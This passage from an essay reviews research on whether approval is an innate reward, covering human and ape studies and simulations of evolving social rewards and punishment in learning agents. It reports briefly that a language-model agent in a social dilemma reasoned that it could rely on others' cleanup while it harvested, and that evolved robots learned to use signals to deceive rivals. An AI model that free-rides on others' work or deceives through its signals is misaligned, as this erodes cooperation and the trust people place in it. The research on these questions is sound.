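Two later studies cast doubt on the idea that agreement is itself a reward. In *Testing the reinforcement learning hypothesis of social conformity* (2021), Levorsen, Ito and colleagues had 25 people do both a conformity task and an ordinary reward-learning task in the scanner. Izuma, who had led the study of praise and money, was a co-author. The two tasks activated some of the same brain areas, but the detailed patterns of activity within those areas were largely different. The researchers found no clear evidence that the two kinds of learning share a mechanism.

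Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, tested the idea through behaviour, in two studies with 359 people. Participants gambled online in groups of three. In each round, everyone chose one of the same two shapes, and then saw what both shapes paid and what the others had chosen. If agreement is rewarding, a person should learn the value of a shape like this:

new value = old value + α × (money + γ × agreement − old value)

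Here α is the speed of learning, agreement is the number of other players who made the same choice, and γ is how much each one's agreement is worth. γ plays the same role as w in the approval formula. In a rival model, people value only money but tend to copy the choices they see others make.

Both models predict some conformity, and people did conform. They were more likely to stick with a shape that had just lost if both other players had chosen it too. To tell the models apart, Mauter and Liljeholm used the fact that people come to like whatever accompanies a reward. The shapes changed colour after each choice, and the colour depended on whether the participant had won and how many others had agreed. If agreement is rewarding, people should come to like the colours that accompany it. In the first study, people came to like the colours that went with winning, but agreement made no difference.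 The copying model also fitted people's choices better in both studies.

The colour test may not be very sensitive. In the second study, people preferred winning colours to losing ones only if the colours had appeared when both other players disagreed with the participant. Agreement also differs from approval, because three strangers picking shapes at the same moment express no opinion of one another. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a reward for agreeing than against a reward for being praised.

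### Children and other apes

Chimpanzees also live in groups that sometimes fight lethal battles with their neighbours. If competition between groups were enough to produce an approval drive, we would expect chimpanzees to care what members of their own group think of them.

In 2012, Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Michael Tomasello gave five-year-old children and chimpanzees opportunities to share and to steal. The children shared more and stole less when another child was watching than when they were alone. The chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not a groupmate was watching.

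Daniel Haun, Yvonne Rekers and Tomasello found a similar difference in conformity in 2014. Two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans each learned a way to solve a problem, and then watched several of their peers solve it differently. The children switched to their peers' method about half the time, while the apes almost never switched. In a follow-up experiment, children switched much more often if their peers stayed than if they left. Their peers' presence didn't affect which method was best, so the children seem to have switched partly for social reasons.

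Competition between groups therefore does not seem to be sufficient. The mechanisms from earlier sections suggest that language and teaching may also be needed. Without language, a chimpanzee can't tell others who stole its food, so the chance that one who didn't see the theft knows about it (q in Nowak's model) stays low. Chimpanzees also teach one another very little, so they would gain less from being ready to accept guidance. A good reputation may therefore be worth less to them. Engelmann and colleagues tested only sharing and stealing, though, and chimpanzees may care about others' reactions in matters such as rank or grooming.

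The Association for Psychological Science describes conformity as innate and much more pronounced in humans than in other primates. The experiments with apes are better evidence that humans conform more than that conformity is innate. By age five, a child has received thousands of smiles and scoldings, and even a two-year-old has had time to learn that fitting in brings benefits. The difference between species could come from different inherited rewards, or from similar inherited rewards and a very different childhood.

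### Byrnes's innate Approval Reward

Byrnes argues that people inherit the reward itself. He proposes a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that reacts to other people's feelings. Its effect depends on whether we regard the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about us.

| | They are not thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
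| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight with them |

The circuit also responds more strongly to people who seem important. Byrnes thinks it tracks importance through physiological arousal, the jolt we feel when someone impressive looks us in the eye. In this account, w differs from person to person, roughly as the product of friendliness and importance. Suppose a student gives her mentor 1 for friendliness and 2 for importance, so that w is 2. A passer-by might score 0.2 and 0.5, so that w is 0.1. In the food-sharing example, an agent kept sharing without repayment if w was above 0.5, so the student would share without repayment to please her mentor but not the passer-by.

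The genes that build this circuit cannot specify what a mentor's admiration looks like, and the mentor is often not there. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how the circuit could still work. Genes can wire up an aversion to the sight of a large spider, but not to the knowledge that one is hiding under the bed. If only the sight were unpleasant, closing your eyes would be enough to stop it. Byrnes therefore thinks that the brain learns to predict when an innate reaction is coming, and that this prediction can trigger the reaction itself. This would make it unpleasant just to think about the hidden spider, and pleasant to think about a mentor's admiration even when she is absent.

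This would explain why imagined approval keeps influencing people when they are alone. In Byrnes's account, imagining approval produces some real reward each time, so the habit can last, whereas a merely learned association should fade as the approval repeatedly failed to arrive. He thinks a typical person may imagine approval thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that this is part of what we call pride. When someone he respects praises one of his blog posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it, and he now thinks he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

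Byrnes derives several other motives from the same reward. People seek credit and avoid blame because they want others to associate them with good results. They seek prestige because they enjoy being with people who admire them. Byrnes thinks pleasing others is rewarding in itself, while some theorists think people do it as a means to prestige. He admits the two views predict nearly the same behaviour.

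Approval also affects which desires people regard as their own. Suppose a woman likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, she will tend to see walking as what she truly wants and reading as a bad habit. If her friends were bookish, she would tend to see them the other way round. Byrnes expects this to affect which activity she uses willpower to do and which desire she would strengthen if she could.

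The hypothesis is broad, which makes it harder to test. According to Byrnes, teenagers who follow fashion want to impress their friends, and those who defy it want to resemble someone else they admire, such as a film character. Both explanations could be right, but to test them we would need to know whom a teenager admired before seeing what the teenager did.

One of Byrnes's readers objected that approval cannot explain how people began to enforce norms. Someone who punishes a liar to show that he values honesty wins approval only if others already know that people punish what they dislike. If nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody would expect to gain approval by starting.

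Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. First, people get angry for reasons that have nothing to do with approval. For example, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. When Beth pushes for sushi, she makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to treat her as an enemy. Everyone sees many such quarrels and learns that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. Second, people can therefore win approval by getting angry. If Carol admires Doris, who values honesty, and Carol gets angry at a liar, Doris will conclude that Carol values honesty too, and Carol will enjoy Doris's approval.

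The reader found this plausible, as long as Byrnes can explain how the brain tells friends from enemies. The reply also means that an approval drive could not have produced norm enforcement on its own, because anger, or some other reason to punish people, had to come first.

Byrnes calls these ideas speculative. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would record whether someone is a friend or an enemy. He suspects they are among the hundreds of small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that no one has studied. He models them on hunger, where one group of neurons is active when an animal is hungry, another is active when it is full, and each inhibits the other. Liu and colleagues found separate neurons for isolation and reunion, which makes such an arrangement more believable but is not evidence that one exists for approval.

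Byrnes thinks that sociopaths have a very weak Approval Reward or none, so they should provide a test. *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Social Conformity and Psychopathic Traits* (Overgaauw, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) screened 1,057 women with a personality questionnaire, then selected 20 from the quarter with the most psychopathic traits and 22 from the quarter with the fewest. In a version of the face-rating task, the two groups conformed to a similar degree, and the nucleus accumbens was active in both when others agreed with them.

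This is some evidence against Byrnes, but the women were healthy volunteers without a diagnosis. Byrnes attributes sociopathy to low physiological arousal, and the two groups did not differ reliably on the closest part of the questionnaire, which measures how little people react to stressful events. The study was also about agreement with strangers, which may not be rewarding for anyone if Mauter and Liljeholm are right.

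### Could people learn to want approval?

The simplest alternative is that approval is a learned reward, like money. A baby's carers smile when they feed, warm or comfort it, so smiles come to predict good things and become rewarding themselves. If a smile precedes something worth 1 to the baby eight times in ten, and nothing the rest of the time, the learned value of a smile will settle at around 0.8. Parents can then use smiles and frowns to teach other behaviour, as *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* describes.

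Such a learned value should fade, though, once approval stops leading to rewards. If it changed as fast as the trained agent's did in the food-sharing example, it would fall from 0.8 to 0.28 after ten unrewarded smiles, and to 0.10 after twenty. People's wish for approval does not seem to disappear so easily. But the behaviourist B. F. Skinner pointed out in 1953 that approval comes before many rewards, including food, help and affection. Even if it stops leading to one of them, it usually still leads to others, so it may never lose its value.

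In Heyes's cultural account, norm psychology depends on two kinds of mental process. The first kind is implicit and genetically inherited, and includes basic forms of learning that many species use for many purposes. A child can learn this way to avoid doing things that get them scolded. The second kind is explicit and specific to norms. Children build it by talking and interacting with others, who teach them to think about what people believe and to reason about what they ought to do. People need these explicit processes to say that a rule is unfair, or to object when a stranger breaks it.

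In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes allows that people may be born more sociable than other apes, with a temperament that makes them unusually tolerant of one another and a tendency to attend to faces and voices. A baby with these traits would get much more practice at winning smiles than a young chimpanzee does. The main disagreement with Byrnes is over whether evolution also had to add a reward for being well thought of.

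Bailey House and colleagues reported in 2020 that children in eight very different societies became responsive to new norms in a similar way, mostly in middle childhood. We would expect this if the capacity to respond to norms is inherited, but it does not rule out learning. Children everywhere depend on adults, acquire a language and spend more time with other children as they get older, so they may all learn much the same thing at about the same age.

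Theriault, Young and Barrett explain the "sense of should" without assuming that approval is rewarding. In their account, the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and uses energy to deal with its errors. Other people are a major source of surprises, and they are easier to predict when we do what they expect. If you take a colleague's usual seat at the weekly meeting, for example, you don't know whether they will laugh, complain or take yours. Meeting expectations saves the energy needed to deal with such surprises, so people come to feel that they should do it.

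This account explains well why people feel pressure to follow pointless customs, but the energy saved may be too small to produce such a strong feeling. A demanding task typically raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%, according to the neurologist Marcus Raichle. Avoiding one awkward moment at a meeting would therefore save the brain very little energy, though a stressful argument also affects the rest of the body. Theriault and colleagues do not claim that the sense of should explains all social behaviour, and they accept that people also want to be liked.

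### Telling the explanations apart

Expectation and approval usually go together, so to separate their effects we need cases where they conflict. Suppose a boy's family expects him to fail an exam but would be delighted if he passed. If he is moved mainly by approval, he should look forward to their reaction. If he is moved mainly by a reluctance to violate expectations, passing should make him slightly uneasy. Researchers could create milder conflicts in the laboratory by telling participants separately what a partner expects of them and what the partner hopes for.

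A better test of whether praise is rewarding could use Mauter and Liljeholm's colours. Players would see one colour when someone they admire praises them and another when the same person is indifferent. If they came to like the first colour more, this would be good evidence that praise is a reward, because merely copying others would not have that effect. It would not show that this reward is inherited, since people can also come to like colours paired with money, whose value is learned.

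Researchers would have to study how the reward develops to find out whether it is inherited. If babies learn to like smiles because of what follows them, those whose carers smile often but respond to their needs unpredictably should like smiles less. If the liking is innate, it should appear early and depend much less on what smiles have led to. Parents pass on both genes and habits, so adopted children would give a clearer answer than children raised by their biological parents.

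The most direct evidence that approval is an inherited reward would be a group of neurons that respond to what others feel about us. If Byrnes is right, damage to these neurons should weaken the wish for approval but leave people able to learn from other rewards and to reason about norms. If approval is only a learned reward, any damage that removes the wish for it should also disrupt other learning. Liu and colleagues found the neurons behind the need for company in mice by switching neurons on and off. Researchers can't do that in healthy people, and mice may not care what other mice think of them.

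## Have simulated agents evolved social rewards by competing to survive?

Researchers can't rerun human evolution to see whether people would come to want approval again, but they can simulate a population of agents that inherit reward functions, learn from them how to behave, and pass them on if they live long enough. At the end, researchers can read every weight directly, which they can't do with a brain scanner.

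Few simulations combine learning with an evolving reward function that responds to other agents, but two experiments do. In Gathering, agents learned but their reward function never changed. In the simulations of conscience, the weight agents gave a norm evolved, but they calculated their best action from a formula instead of learning it.

### Prey that came to like company

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated a walled square in which round prey search for food while larger round predators hunt them. A prey animal gains one unit of energy from each item of food. A predator gains 60% of the energy of any prey it catches. Living and moving use up energy, and an agent dies if it runs out. The risk of death also rises with age and when energy is low. An agent with plenty of energy reproduces without a mate. The researchers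 never score the agents' fitness. Some agents find enough food and live long enough to leave more descendants than others.

Each newborn inherits four weights from its parent, with random changes that are usually small. They determine its reward at every step:

reward = w_eat × food eaten + 0.01 × w_act × effort + 0.1 × w_prey × nearness of prey + 0.1 × w_pred × nearness of predators

Nearness is 1 when the agent touches the closest animal of that kind and 0 when its sensors detect none. A prey animal with w_eat = 10 and w_prey = 20 gets a reward of 10 from a meal. Each step it spends at a nearness of 0.5 to another prey animal gives it 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1, so ten such steps are as rewarding as a meal. If w_prey were −20, the same ten steps would cancel out the meal's reward.

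Newborns inherit nothing that their parents learned. Each starts with a random neural network and learns to move by trial and error, using its own reward. A liking for company can therefore spread only if the young animals that have it learn behavior that helps them leave more offspring.

Kanagawa and Doya point out that an animal cannot learn from its own death, so a fear of predators has to be inborn. The same reasoning applies to any other preference that keeps an animal alive, perhaps including a desire for approval. If early humans killed bullies, as Boehm and Wrangham think, the bullies could not learn from being killed, but an inborn dislike of others' anger could have saved them.

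All four weights began close to zero. Each run lasted 10.24 million steps, or about 500 generations of prey and 50 of predators. The researchers ran the default world five times with different random seeds. Food became rewarding for both species. In most runs, prey also evolved a positive reward for being near other prey. Predators mostly evolved a positive reward for being near one another too, perhaps because following another predator leads to places with more prey.

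Fear of predators evolved less consistently. In three runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators. In the other two, most evolved a positive one, and these prey also strongly liked company. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups made fleeing less necessary for each animal.

In one run, the prey's family tree split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One lineage liked company, mostly had no fear of predators, and lived in larger groups. Members of the other were more often alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The sociable lineage was larger until the fearful, solitary one overtook it between 8 and 9 million steps. By the end of the run, most prey disliked both company and predators, though a sociable minority survived.

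Other runs split in similar ways, but with different majorities. Because the majority could still change late in a run, five runs are too few to tell whether a liking for company would last.

### A common enemy

Kanagawa and Doya then changed how often new food appeared, and made predators better or worse hunters by changing the size of their mouths. They also replaced the predators with pitfalls, fixed hazards that took 10 units of energy from any agent that touched them.

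| World | Average prey | Average predators | Prey's reward for company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 349 | 23 | Positive in most runs |
| Weaker predators | 398 | 23 | Lower |
| Stronger predators | 331 | 22 | Higher |
| Less food | 375 | 19 | Negative in more of the prey |
| More food | 342 | 25 | Negative in fewer of the prey |
| Pitfalls, no predators | 424 | 0 | Consistently negative |

Stronger predators increased both fear and the liking for company. Scarcer food reduced the liking for company, which Kanagawa and Doya attribute to the advantage of foraging alone. But scarcer food also reduced the number of predators by a fifth, so prey needed less protection. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

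The runs with pitfalls are the best evidence of what competition for food does by itself. In all five runs that Kanagawa and Doya report, agents evolved to dislike one another. They also evolved to like the pitfalls, because uneaten food collected there. The runs were an imperfect test of removing predators, since agents that crowded around the same few places may have had extra reasons to avoid company. Still, competing for food was not enough to make these agents sociable.

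Where a liking for company did evolve, it was intrinsic. If the predators vanished halfway through a sociable animal's life, its reward function would still reward being near others, so it would keep seeking them out. Selection might remove the liking, but only over many generations.

This liking need not involve any concern for the companions. Prey in the simulation cannot feed, warn or defend one another. One possible benefit of a group is that a predator may catch another member first. A prey animal that joined for this reason would gain from its neighbours' deaths, although its reward function includes only how near they are.

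### Two games about apples

In an older experiment, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) examined whether evolution could produce something closer to concern for others. Their paper, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used two social dilemmas that have since become standard tests for learning agents. In both, five players move around a grid for 1,000 steps and get one point for every apple they collect.

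In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and waste builds up in a separate body of water. As the water gets dirtier, the apples grow more slowly and eventually stop. An agent has to leave the field to clean the water, which earns no reward, while the others can stay and eat.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in a patch that someone has stripped bare. Each player gains by picking quickly, but if they all do, the orchard dies and they collect fewer apples in total.

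Games of this kind are still hard for much more capable agents. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests current language models on versions of both dilemmas and finds that none fully resolves either. Stronger models mostly delay the failure. One agent reasoned, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

Wang and colleagues gave each of their agents a reward with two parts:

total reward = own points + u(recent points of all five players)

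A tiny neural network computes u. It has five inputs and two hidden units, so evolution had only 14 numbers to adjust. The network could reward an agent for other players' success, penalize the agent for it, or ignore it. "Recent" points fade by 2.5% per step, so an apple counts for about half as much after 27 steps. Without this memory, an agent could not connect its cleaning with the apples that others ate a little later.

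The researchers trained a population of 50 agents and drew five for each game. An agent's fitness was its own score, without u. Successful agents passed on their reward networks, with small mutations, and the behaviour they had learned. Kanagawa and Doya's prey could not pass on learned behaviour. As in the simulations of conscience, enjoying others' success could spread only through its effects on behaviour.

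### The designers chose who met whom

Agents without a reward network collected almost no apples in Cleanup. In Harvest, each group of them collected about 400 in total, the amount a group gets when everyone picks as fast as possible. When the researchers matched agents at random and let each evolve its own reward network, the agents did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.

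A simple example explains the failure in Cleanup. Suppose a spell of cleaning makes the cleaner miss 3 apples but grows 10 more, which the five players share equally. The cleaner loses one apple overall, and each of the others gains two. An agent that is rewarded when other players get apples will want to clean, so it will score 3 points less than the others in its game and pass on its reward network less often.

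Wang and colleagues then imposed assortment by ranking agents by how much they had recently cleaned and putting agents of similar rank in the same game. In Harvest, they ranked agents by how far their score fell below the group's average. If all five players in the example clean, each gains 10 apples and misses 3, so a group of cleaners does far better than a group of shirkers. By Fletcher and Doebeli's formula, cleaning spreads if the average cleaner has over 0.5 more cleaning partners than the average shirker.

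Cooperation required both this matching and a social reward. With the matching, agents that had reward networks cooperated very well, while agents without them did no better than before. Even in a group of cleaners, an agent that values only its own apples gains by leaving the cleaning to the others, and it soon learns to do so.

In a third design, Wang and colleagues went back to random matching but gave all five players in a game the same reward network. Each player still had its own learned behaviour, which spread according to that player's score, but the reward network spread according to the group's total score. In the example, a spell of cleaning adds 7 to that total, so selection favours a reward that leads players to clean.

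| Players in each game | What decides which reward networks spread | Result in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Random, each with its own reward network | Individual score | As bad as having none |
| Similar cooperators, each with its own reward network | Individual score | High |
| Random, all with one shared reward network | Group's total score | High |

The shared networks did as well as a reward some of the same researchers had earlier designed by hand to reflect people's dislike of unequal outcomes. In Cleanup, the evolved network was simple and rewarded an agent when other agents got rewards. In Harvest, it had two parts that worked in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues think agents may have needed a more complicated reward there to keep one another from eating too much.

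The experimenters, not the agents, created the conditions that made these rewards succeed. A program chose everyone's partners using a perfect record of who cleaned, which no agent could fake. With shared networks, all five players in a game had the same reward, so an unselfish reward never had to compete against a selfish one within a game. Wang and colleagues conclude that naive natural selection did not produce cooperation.

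The researchers suggest that a shared network could represent a cultural norm that spreads when the groups following it do well. The comparison is reasonable, but human groups have to get their members to adopt a norm, while the researchers built the network into every agent.

### How related must competitors be?

Experiments with evolved robots make it easier to measure how much these conditions matter. The robots have no reward function and do not learn. Their genes set the connections of a small neural network that controls what they do, so only their behaviour evolves. But researchers can set the robots' relatedness exactly, which is nearly impossible with animals.

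Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food towards a wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep its value or split a larger value equally among the other seven. They evolved 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations of five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit.

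The robots evolved to share whenever their relatedness exceeded c/b, the giver's loss divided by the others' gain, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When relatedness equaled c/b, selection had no effect on sharing, and the amount of sharing drifted to different levels in different populations. Unrelated robots shared almost nothing, even when the others gained a hundred times what the giver lost.

Unrelated robots can still work together when each of them benefits. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes an arena with large tokens that took at least two robots to move. Delivering one gave each of the group's ten members a point. When there were only large tokens, robots in all 20 populations evolved to work together to push them. The researchers then added small tokens that a robot could push alone to earn a point for itself.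 Unrelated robots now pushed the small tokens, while clones kept pushing mostly the large ones.

Competition can also select against accidental helping. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots met random partners from their population and had no memory, so they couldn't repay help or withhold it from partners that hadn't helped them. After 500 generations, they helped less often than they would have without being able to see their partners, so they were actively avoiding helping. Robots paired with their own clones evolved to help often.

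These results agree with those from Cleanup. Competition for individual success does not lead unrelated agents to give something up to help others when they meet at random and cannot keep track of one another. Kanagawa and Doya's prey are consistent with this, because staying near one another protected them without requiring them to give anything up.

### Social rewards that researchers chose

Other experiments give learning agents a social reward and measure how it affects their fitness. Of these, *Emerging Social Awareness* (Sequeira, Melo and colleagues, 2011) uses the reward most like approval. In it, two agents search a small maze for food. Each gains one point of fitness for every step it is full and loses 0.15 for every step it is hungry.

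Their reward has three parts. The first is fitness. The second is positive if the agent that ate last lets the other eat in its presence, and negative if it eats as well. Sequeira and colleagues interpret this as a signal of acceptance by the other agent. The third rewards the same restraint whether or not the other agent is there, and they compare it to living up to one's own standards. In the terms used earlier, the second part stands in for approval and the third for an internalised norm.

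The researchers searched for the three weights that gave the pair the highest total fitness over 100,000 steps:

| Situation | Weights on fitness, acceptance, own standards | Total fitness with these weights | Total fitness of selfish pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One food source, nearer to whoever ate last | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2,356 | −4,030 |
| Two food sources | 0.20, 0.80, 0.00 | 13,970 | 13,629 |
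| One food source, one agent stronger | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 8,019 | 442 |

The pair did much better with social rewards when food was limited, but the agent that would have won under selfish learning had a lot to lose by sharing. With one food source, selfish learning typically left one agent to starve. An agent that was hungry throughout would lose 15,000, so the other would have to gain about 11,000 for the pair to total −4,030. If two sharing agents split their total of 2,356 equally, each would get less than 1,200.

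Selection on individual fitness might favour a selfish agent over a sharing one, but Sequeira and colleagues compared only pairs with matching rewards. They chose the weights to benefit the pair, as Wang and colleagues did with shared networks. The program also calculates the "acceptance" from who ate last, so the other agent can neither give nor withhold it.

*The Influence of Social Display in Competitive Multiagent Learning* (Sequeira, Melo and Paiva, 2014) describes a later experiment in which 100 agents competed for a limited supply of food. Agents got a positive reward for meeting a well-fed companion and a negative reward for meeting a hungry one. When there was enough food for half the population at a time, giving this reward more weight raised average fitness, because agents learned to take turns. When there was much more or much less food, the weight made little difference to average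 fitness.

It also made the population more unequal. Some agents ate far more than others, and those who ate less had learned to get much of their reward from seeing the others well fed. Since every agent in a population had the same weight, the experiment did not test whether an agent with a weight of zero would have exploited the rest and spread. Sequeira and colleagues suggested that future work let the weights differ.

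More recent work has also mostly built in the social motive rather than letting it evolve. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each of 64 learning agents a different set of six genes. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus its partner's payoff weighted by the share of genes they had in common. Helping gave the partner a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1 to the helper, so by Hamilton's rule agents should help partners who share more than a third of their genes, which means at least three of the six. The agents learned to do this, while agents rewarded only for their own payoff all refused to help. The experiment shows that learners act on such a reward once they have it, but Rosseau and colleagues leave evolving the population to future work.

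Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study selection by humans. Copies of an AI agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Suppose humans reward the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in 20%, and only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce, leaving two copies each. If a share p of copies choose the task, their number grows in the long run by a factor of

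2 × p^0.8 × (1 − p)^0.2

per generation. This is 1.21 when p is 0.8 and 1.16 when p is 0.9. If every copy chooses the task, all of them die the first time humans reward conduct. The most successful population therefore matches its choices to how often humans reward each one, even though an individual copy would be rewarded more often by always choosing the task.

In this model, humans' wishes affect which copies survive, and selection changes the proportion of copies making each choice. But a copy can behave in the favoured way without finding human approval rewarding.

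### What the agents came to want

Byrnes distinguishes sympathy from approval. The network that evolved in Cleanup resembles sympathy, because it makes other agents' gains rewarding. The liking that evolved in prey is more basic and resembles the need for company that Liu and colleagues found in mice.

Both differ from an approval drive. Suppose a neighbour wants an agent to stand on a blue tile, though doing so feeds nobody. A sociable prey animal would go there only if the tile brought it closer to others. An agent from Cleanup would ignore the request because standing on the tile grows no apples. An agent that wanted approval would stand there to get a smile from the neighbour.

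Evolution could not have produced this third kind of agent in either experiment, because it could only change the weights the researchers had put in the reward function, and none of them applied to approval. The prey could detect how near another animal was and what kind it was, but could not express an opinion of it. The agents in Cleanup and Harvest saw one another's scores directly. The lack of an approval drive in these experiments is therefore no evidence that competition cannot produce one.

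The agents also could not care about some individuals' wishes more than others', whereas for humans the value of approval depends heavily on who gives it. Each game in Wang and colleagues' study brought together a new random group, so the networks did not learn to treat particular players differently. A prey animal's sensors did not identify which other prey animal was nearby.

Wang and colleagues suggest replacing their agents' perfect knowledge of one another's rewards with a signal such as a smile or a frown. This would be closer to approval, but agents would also have to be able to choose when to smile. If a smile only showed how many apples an agent had eaten, it would convey that agent's welfare rather than its opinion of another agent.

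### When signals become lures

Agents that can choose their signals can use them to deceive. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with food and poison. Both gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only from close up. Each robot could turn on a blue light that the others could see. A robot that showed others the food risked being crowded out, because only eight robots could feed at once.

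The researchers formed colonies of either clones or unrelated robots, and produced each new generation from either the best individuals or the best colonies. For each of the four combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations.

Useful signals evolved if the robots were clones, if selection favoured whole colonies, or both. When both conditions held, robots in 12 populations mainly lit up near the food, and those in the other eight tended to light up near the poison. Lighting up near the food worked better, but populations that marked the poison could not easily switch, because a robot that changed the meaning of its light would have misled the robots still using the old meaning.

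When robots were unrelated and selected individually, they evolved to light up far from the food. Other robots still tended to approach the light, and these colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. Floreano and colleagues think that robots flashed at random at first, and that there was more blue light at the food because many robots gathered there. Robots would then have evolved to approach blue light, which made it possible to lure rivals away with it.

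Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed this process more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. The robots' light became a better guide to food until about the 16th generation, and then the robots evolved to conceal food they had found. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food.

The robots remained somewhat attracted to blue light. Their average attraction settled at about 0.06 on a scale where 0 means indifference, compared with 0.20 in robots that the researchers forced to flash at random. As the signal became less informative, robots responded to it less, so those that still lit up near food lost less. Selection against honest signalling therefore weakened before such signalling disappeared.

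Something similar could happen to approval among unrelated competitors. Suppose smiling takes no energy, and an agent with w = 2 gives away a portion of food whenever doing so earns a smile. Its neighbours gain by smiling at every gift, even if they never give anything back. Agents with a lower w keep more food and leave more offspring, so the average w falls. As it falls, smiling brings in less food. If approval followed the same course as the blue light, the average w would end up small but above zero.

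A stronger drive for approval could last if smiles remained a good predictor of others' later behaviour. Clones would have little reason to mislead one another, but unrelated agents would need some way to penalise false approval, such as refusing to deal with flatterers who never return a favour.

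## What happens when learning agents can judge and punish one another?

Punishment can make unrelated agents comply, and a learning agent can respond to it within its own lifetime. The agent might therefore learn to do what others want without any change to its reward function. Researchers have tested this by keeping the reward function constant and letting agents learn when to punish and when to obey.

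### What selfish learners do by default

In Gathering, the agents that Leibo and colleagues trained learned to attack each other when apples were scarce. Selfish learners can also learn to work together if doing so earns them more reward. In the researchers' second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either wolf catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint catch or the distance was larger. Some pairs met first and then set out together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

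Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were less cooperative in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the reward for removing a rival comes only later.

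Left to themselves, then, these agents learned whatever paid and was within their ability. Adding punishment changes what pays.

### Practice at punishing

Agents have to learn how to punish before punishment can teach others to obey. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied this with groups of eight agents that forage for coloured berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, the berries it eats are worth only 1 point. By then it has eaten many other berries and cannot tell which one harmed it. Without any rules, the agents never learned to avoid pink berries.

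In other populations, eating a pink berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent could fire a beam that took 35 points from its target and 20 from the user. If the target had broken the taboo, the user also received the 35 points and so gained 15 overall. These agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries because punishment came much sooner than the illness.

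A third set of populations had an additional taboo on a harmless berry. Köster and colleagues call this a "silly rule", like human customs about hair or clothing that have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. For part of the training, groups with the silly rule earned more than groups with only the useful taboo, even though their agents lost points enforcing the extra rule and missed out on good food. The difference was clearest in the fourth and fifth tenths of the run.

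The agents first stopped hitting innocent agents, then got better at hitting rule-breakers, and only then learned to avoid the taboo berries. The silly rule produced more rule-breakers early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Chasing an offender takes the same skill whatever the offender ate, so this practice also helped them enforce the useful taboo. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). In the 15 with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance.

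The researchers built in the rules, the colour change and the 15-point gain. They acknowledge that they gave agents a "hefty reward" for punishing and did not show that punishment would evolve.

### Learning what the group punishes

Köster's agents lived under fixed rules, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the rules emerge as the agents learn. Each agent has a classifier, a separate neural network that predicts whether the group would punish the agent in view. The classifier learns from a public record of every chance one agent had to zap another and whether it did. An agent gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when the classifier does not.

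In one of their games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster as it becomes more common, so everyone benefits if the group plants a single colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, so others can see who has been planting.

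At first, the agents zap roughly at random. If they happen to zap grey agents slightly more often, their classifiers pick up the pattern and the bonus strengthens it. On average over 20 runs, the most common colour came to make up more than half of the berries. The groups also earned more than groups without classifiers, even counting the losses from punishment. They did not zap less, so the improvement came from whom they zapped.

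Some groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred. Punishment kept them on blue, as Boyd and Richerson's theory predicts, because an agent that switched colour risked being zapped for differing from the group.

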